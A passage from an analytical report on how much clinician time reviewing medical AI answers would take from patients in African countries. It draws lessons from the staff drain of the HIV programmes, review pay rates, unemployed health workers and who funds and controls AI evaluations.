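The Rwandan count comes from The New Times' *Govt scales up advanced healthcare training to meet growing demand* and covers fully licensed doctors, including dental surgeons, in August 2024. It works out at about 1.6 per 10,000 people, much closer to the older counts than to the GBD estimate. The number should rise, because Rwanda plans to quadruple the number of trained health professionals in four years (Ministry of Health, *4×4 Health Workforce Reform records significant midterm progress*, 2026).

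Grading a test takes almost no clinician time away from patients at either count, even for the test in the second row, which gives a separate error rate for every district. Checking every answer the AI gives would occupy a third of Rwanda's doctors, which no ministry could accept.

The 10% sample is harder to judge. It would take 74 doctors, only 3% of the country's total but enough to staff about five district hospitals if each has 15. It would also achieve little more than the option in the second row, since nine out of ten dangerous answers would still reach patients unread.

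### What the HIV programmes hired

PEPFAR, the United States government's HIV programme, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began paying for HIV treatment in Africa in the early 2000s. Their contractors needed clinicians who already knew the national health system, as a local reviewer must. In a Zambian study, *What impact do Global Health Initiatives have on human resources*, 9 of the 15 health workers interviewed at these organisations had recently left the public sector. Most of the staff who introduced HIV treatment at Zambia's first two public sites in 2002 had also left to join organisations that supported the same treatment from outside.

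The best count of doctors leaving the public sector comes from Mozambique. Sherr, Mussa and colleagues (2012), in *Brain Drain and Health Workforce Distortions in Mozambique*, traced 723 doctors who had qualified between 1980 and 2006. They asked former classmates where each doctor worked and checked the answers with employers. By July 2010, 181 had left the public sector. Of these, 68 had gone abroad and 113 were still in Mozambique, 75 of them at non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Sixty-six of the 113 worked for employers whose main funder was PEPFAR.

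The 10% sample in the illustration would therefore occupy about as many doctors as Mozambique had at NGOs after several years of HIV funding.

Doctors left public service for NGOs quickly and rarely returned. Of the 574 doctors in public service in May 2008, 36 had joined an NGO by July 2010, while only 7 had emigrated. Of the 135 already outside the public sector in 2008, 3 returned to it. The loss was also greater than the head count suggests, because 41 of the 113 doctors had held senior management posts, such as provincial director.

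Higher pay was a major reason clinicians left their jobs. Cailhol, Craveiro and colleagues (2013) found in *Analysis of human resources for health strategies and policies in 5 countries* that NGOs with Global Fund money in Burundi paid two to three times the public rate in 2009. *Global Health Initiatives and aid effectiveness* describes an organisation in Uganda with PEPFAR support that reportedly paid three times as much as private non-profit hospitals and clinics. It received 300 applications for clinical jobs it advertised in early 2004.

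The effect on other services is much less clear. In *Vertical funding, non-governmental organizations, and health system strengthening*, nearly all the public-sector managers interviewed in Mozambique called the loss of staff the greatest problem with money earmarked for single diseases. District health officers in Uganda complained of vacancies, heavier workloads and low morale, but many also credited PEPFAR with more staff and better performance, according to *District Health Officer Perceptions of PEPFAR's Influence on the Health System*. These managers' impressions are good evidence that the departures caused trouble, but they can't show how many births went unattended or how many children missed a vaccine.

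The programmes also gave health systems a great deal in return. The number of Mozambicans on HIV treatment rose from about 8,000 in 2004 to 134,000 in 2009. Some of the people treated were clinicians. *Investment in HIV/AIDS programs* reports that in Malawi, a year of treatment had saved the lives of at least 250 out of 1,022 health workers. In Kenya, the Clinton Foundation, the Global Fund and PEPFAR agreed to pay the salaries of more than 2,000 additional health workers for a limited period.

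Grading an AI model's answers does not treat patients, so it is worth a doctor's time only if somebody uses the grades to fix or reject the model.

### Attempts to stop the losses

Cailhol and colleagues interviewed officials, managers and NGO staff in five countries between 2007 and 2011 and recorded what governments tried.

| Country | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Angola | A decree bringing NGO salaries into line with public ones | Some staff returned to the public sector |
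| South Africa (one province) | NGOs agreed not to hire public staff from that province | They still hired from other provinces |
| Mozambique | A decree on the pay of NGO staff placed in public facilities | NGOs stopped placing staff there, and their other salaries stayed higher |
| Burundi | Higher public salaries after a strike, with extra pay for rural posts | Staff returned, but donor funding had also stopped growing |
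| Lesotho | Extra pay for nurses in HIV care, later for all public nurses | Basic salaries stayed low |

Burundi and Lesotho also tried sharing the HIV bonuses among everyone at a facility, but each share was very small. The results suggest that a government needs either money or bargaining power. Angola could dictate NGO salaries because it depended little on aid, unlike Burundi, where outside money covered 45% of health spending.

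NGOs have also tried to regulate themselves. Those that sign a code of conduct launched in 2008 agree to limit hiring from the public sector and to avoid pay that draws staff away from it. The code is voluntary, and health ministries can't enforce it.

Such agreements would be harder to apply to AI review. A provincial health office knows when an NGO opens a clinic, but a developer can recruit doctors through social media, as the AfriMed-QA project did, and pay them for work they do at home. The ministry has more power when a developer wants to run its system in public clinics, because it could allow this only if the developer limits reviewers' hours and pays for replacement staff.

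### How many reviews equal a month's salary

Under a 2017 agreement, a Kenyan medical intern should earn 206,000 shillings a month, or $1,566 according to Semafor's *Doctors' strike reveals unemployment crisis for Kenyan medics* in 2024. At 1,700 hours a year, that is about $11 an hour. The table compares this salary with what three projects paid clinicians. The Rwandan price appears twice because it is unclear whether it covered one answer or six.

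| Published pay | Work that earns $1,566 | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rwandan grading, at $9.17 an answer | 171 answers | 14 at 5 minutes each, 57 at 20 minutes |
| Rwandan grading, at $1.53 an answer | About 1,020 answers | 85 at 5 minutes each |
| Kenyan doctors' written answers, at $4.90 each | 320 answers | 53–80 at 10–15 minutes each |
| AfriMed-QA, lowest rate, $5 an hour | Varied | 313 |
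| AfriMed-QA, highest rate, $100 an hour | Varied | 16 |

The Kenyan doctors, some less than a year into practice, earned between $20 and $29 an hour, roughly two to three times an intern's rate. NGOs in Burundi offered about the same pay advantage. The advantage would be smaller for an experienced family physician, whose salary is higher.

Review pay would be larger relative to salary for many other health workers. *Investing in the health workforce*, an analysis of East and Southern Africa, puts the wages of all Kenya's trained health workers at $1.6 billion. Kenya's labour market analysis implies a workforce of about 190,000, so the average wage is roughly $710 a month. A worker would need 78 reviews a month at $9.17 each to match that. Some foreign doctors in Kenyan private hospitals earn 40,000 shillings a month, or about $300, according to the doctors' union leader quoted in The Standard's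 *Davji Atellah*. They could match their salary with 33 reviews a month. A public doctor in a country that pays $500 a month would need 55.

Whether pay at these rates leads people to leave their jobs also depends on how long the work lasts. Grading 500 cases twice, at $9.17 per grading, would cost about $9,200. That is less than one intern earns in six months, and it would be split among several people, so no doctor would resign for it. Permanently reviewing a 10% sample would create 74 full-time positions, and many doctors in public hospitals would apply if those positions paid $25 an hour.

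### Trained clinicians without jobs

The HIV programmes hired mostly people who already had posts, but AI projects could hire from the many who are unemployed. WHO's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) estimates that 943,000 trained health workers in its African Region had no job in 2024, although the region has only 46% of the health workers it needs. Down To Earth's *Africa adopts plan to add 3 million health workers by 2035* puts unemployment among new graduates at 46% to 69%.

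James Avoka Asamani, who leads WHO's health workforce team, told MyJoyOnline (2026) that the cause was a "shortage of jobs", not a surplus of health workers. Governments often can't pay for the posts their hospitals need. *Investing in the health workforce* found that employing every trained health worker in 11 countries would cost an average of 3.2% of national income, and as much as 10% in Lesotho. Pieterse (2025) reports in *Health Workers in Sub-Saharan Africa* that between 2016 and 2021 the International Monetary Fund asked 13 countries with severe shortages of health workers to cut their public wage bills.

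Kenya's health ministry counted 27,243 health professionals as unemployed or underemployed in 2021, about 14% of the active workforce, while the country was short of 59,966. The Standard reported these figures in November 2026 in *Why Kenya has jobless health workers as hospitals struggle with staff shortages*, adding that public facilities took about 11 months to fill a vacancy even when they had the money. The doctors' union claimed in January 2026 that over 4,000 doctors had no job. The union campaigns for more hiring, so its figure could be too high, but half that number would still exceed the 735 full-time doctors needed to check every answer in the illustration.

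Unemployed clinicians have time to review, but many lack the knowledge a local reviewer needs because they aren't practising. Over 3,000 of Kenya's unemployed doctors in 2024 were still waiting for an internship, so they had never managed patients on their own. They could check an AI's answer against the national guideline, but they would struggle to judge what a dispensary can do when it has run out of antimalarials.

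Other clinicians are better prepared to review medical AI. In October 2026, allAfrica's *'We Are Willing to Work but the Posts Are Not There'* described young doctors in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal who had completed a two-year internship and then community service, in one case at a hospital in the rural north. The doctors estimated that between 100 and 200 doctors in the province were looking for work. Their knowledge is recent, but it will go out of date if they spend several years only reading AI answers.

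One solution is for a project to pay an unemployed clinician to spend two days a week on review and three in a public clinic. Patients would gain three days of care a week, and the reviewer would keep her knowledge current. This arrangement would cost more per review but would resemble the Kenyan agreement on 2,000 additional staff more than the hiring in Mozambique.

### When review costs patients nothing

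Review takes no care away from patients if the reviewer would not otherwise have treated anyone in those hours. This is clearly true of an unemployed doctor at home. It is also true of an employed nurse who grades answers on her day off, provided that she isn't too tired to work safely the next morning.

Health workers without a paid post may still be working, though. Pieterse cites studies from Sierra Leone, Liberia, Guinea, Nigeria and Niger in which trained staff without secure employment worked informally in public facilities. Some charged patients unofficial fees, and some filled in for salaried colleagues who hadn't come to work. If a project hired a Sierra Leonean nurse from the official list of the unemployed, a village clinic could lose the only person who opened it in the mornings. A recruiter would have to ask candidates what work they do each day as well as whether they have a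 contract.

Employed clinicians who review during working hours take time from patients, even if they never resign. WHO estimates that absenteeism already wastes up to 20% of the wage bill for health workers. Sherr and colleagues counted doctors as public employees if they consulted part-time but kept their public posts, so a study like theirs would miss this lost time. A ministry could detect it by comparing the times reviewers submit their grades with their clinic schedules.

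If an employed clinician leaves, the damage depends on how quickly someone replaces her. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, note that a rural nurse might see more than 70 patients a day. At that rate, if her post stayed empty for 11 months, about 15,000 visits would either fall to her colleagues or not happen. Paying for a replacement before she leaves would avoid most of this, and Kenya would have plenty of applicants.

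Unpaid review also has drawbacks. Brey and colleagues, two of whom work for the Gates Foundation, argue that AI in primary care needs staff whose job includes watching for errors, and that without them the responsibility falls on already overworked clinicians. The nurse-midwives in Rajasthan, who had no extra time or pay for answering ASHAs' questions, mostly didn't reply.

Money spent on review could pay for care instead. WHO estimates that countries in the region would need to spend about $4 more per person a year to close their workforce gap. For Rwanda's 14 million people, this would be $56 million a year, less than half the cost of having doctors check every AI answer at the full Rwandan price. A donor who could afford to have every answer checked would do more good by hiring clinicians to see patients.

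### Doctors who might emigrate, and nurses as reviewers

Review work could help a country keep its doctors. WHO reports that nearly 46% of health workers in the region intend to migrate, and Ghana News Agency reports that for every ten doctors and nurses working there, at least one works abroad. A doctor who can supplement a public salary may be less tempted to leave. At $9.17 for 20 minutes' work, a doctor reviewing for five hours a week would earn about $600 a month, which would raise a Kenyan intern's income by more than a third.

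The data from Mozambique offer some support for this. Among doctors who had left the public sector, 41 of the 60 who had qualified in the 1980s were abroad, compared with 5 of the 31 who had qualified between 2000 and 2006. Well-paid NGO jobs may have kept the younger doctors in the country. But the older doctors also had closer ties to Portugal, the former colonial power, and had had more time to emigrate. And a provincial hospital still lost a doctor when she left for an NGO in Maputo.

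Review work can also keep only a limited number of doctors from emigrating. A 500-case test provides 333 hours of work. Six doctors working five hours a week would finish it in less than three months, which is too short a time to plan a career around. Only a permanent programme could influence a decision to emigrate, but it would also take the most time from patients unless it hired additional staff.

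Nurses and clinical officers could do much of the work. Rwanda had 15,271 registered nurses in 2024, so checking all 15 million answers would take up the working hours of 5% of them, compared with 34% of Rwanda's doctors. South Africa set an encouraging precedent when its government authorised nurses to start HIV patients on antiretroviral drugs after a trial showed that this was safe, although professional councils had resisted the change. Reviewing written advice is less risky than prescribing, and a nurse often knows better than a hospital doctor what is possible in a small clinic.

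A professional licence isn't enough to make someone a good reviewer. WHO's report says that health workers in the region diagnose about 62% of cases correctly and treat only 40% of those appropriately, so they get both right in about a quarter of cases. Some of these errors come from missing tests and drugs, but others come from gaps in knowledge that would also affect a reviewer's grading. Projects could therefore give candidates a set of answers with planted errors and hire those who find most of the errors, whatever their profession. Studying the national guideline for such a test might also improve a clinician's practice, though the Rwandan and Kenyan studies didn't test this.

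Retired nurses could also work as reviewers. In Lesotho, international NGOs employed them to mentor staff working to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. This took nobody from a clinic, but Cailhol and colleagues found that pay became the biggest difficulty when the government took over, because the NGOs had paid more. A ministry that inherited a review programme from a foreign developer would face the same problem.

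### Who pays for African evaluations and controls the results

In the HIV programmes, foreign funders kept control of most of the money, and Mozambique's health ministry lost doctors to organisations whose budgets it didn't set. PEPFAR spent up to half a billion dollars a year in the country, about as much as the ministry's whole budget. *NGOs, austerity, and universal health coverage in Mozambique* reports that over 90% of PEPFAR's spending went to American NGOs outside the government's accounts.

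AI evaluation in Africa has a similar weakness. In a November 2026 survey of twelve projects, Adan and colleagues asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the money, computers and access to models. The funders included the Hewlett Foundation and the Lacuna Fund, which supports data collection. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies gave credits for their own services. Researchers must apply to these programmes again for each project or period, and the commercial programmes don't disclose their rules on what researchers may publish.

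African teams designed eight of the twelve evaluations, but only two also controlled the resources they needed. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used a Hewlett grant to test speech recognition. A South African university team studied the sentiment of tweets using its own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. Adan and colleagues rated only these two as highly independent. The link between controlling resources and being independent is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to rerun a test as part of independence. They also treat a grant as under the evaluators' control because the funder can't withdraw it midway, although the work may still stop when the grant ends.

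Three of the projects were medical. One was the Kenyan critique of HealthBench. In another, Georgia Tech and Google used published literature to test what models knew about African herbal remedies, and no authors were from African institutions. For the third, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied ultrasound scans of 120 pregnancies, and a team in Barcelona did all the analysis. The team used a single ordinary graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware can't have been what excluded the African hospitals from the analysis. The hospitals' ten co-authors received credit for collecting images.

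Clinicians who grade AI answers could easily end up in the same position as the hospitals that supplied the scans. The survey doesn't cover their pay or the grading studies in Rwanda and Nairobi, but those studies also relied on few funders. The Gates Foundation paid for the Rwandan study, the Kenyan comparison based on nurses' questions and the Nairobi trial, and OpenAI paid for the earlier Nairobi study. The funding doesn't make the results wrong, and one published result from the trial was disappointing. But a health ministry that wants to know whether next year's model is safe would depend on a foundation or a developer to pay for the study.

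Adan and colleagues recommend funding that lasts several years and gives local evaluators the right to choose what they test and to publish the results. For clinical review, the contract should also leave the cases, rubrics and grades with the ministry or a local university. Kenyan staff could then run a new model on 500 existing cases and do the first round of grading with a model that had been checked against the doctors' grades. Doctors would read only the disputed answers and any cases that a new guideline had changed, so reviewing each new model would take them away from patients for fewer hours than the last.
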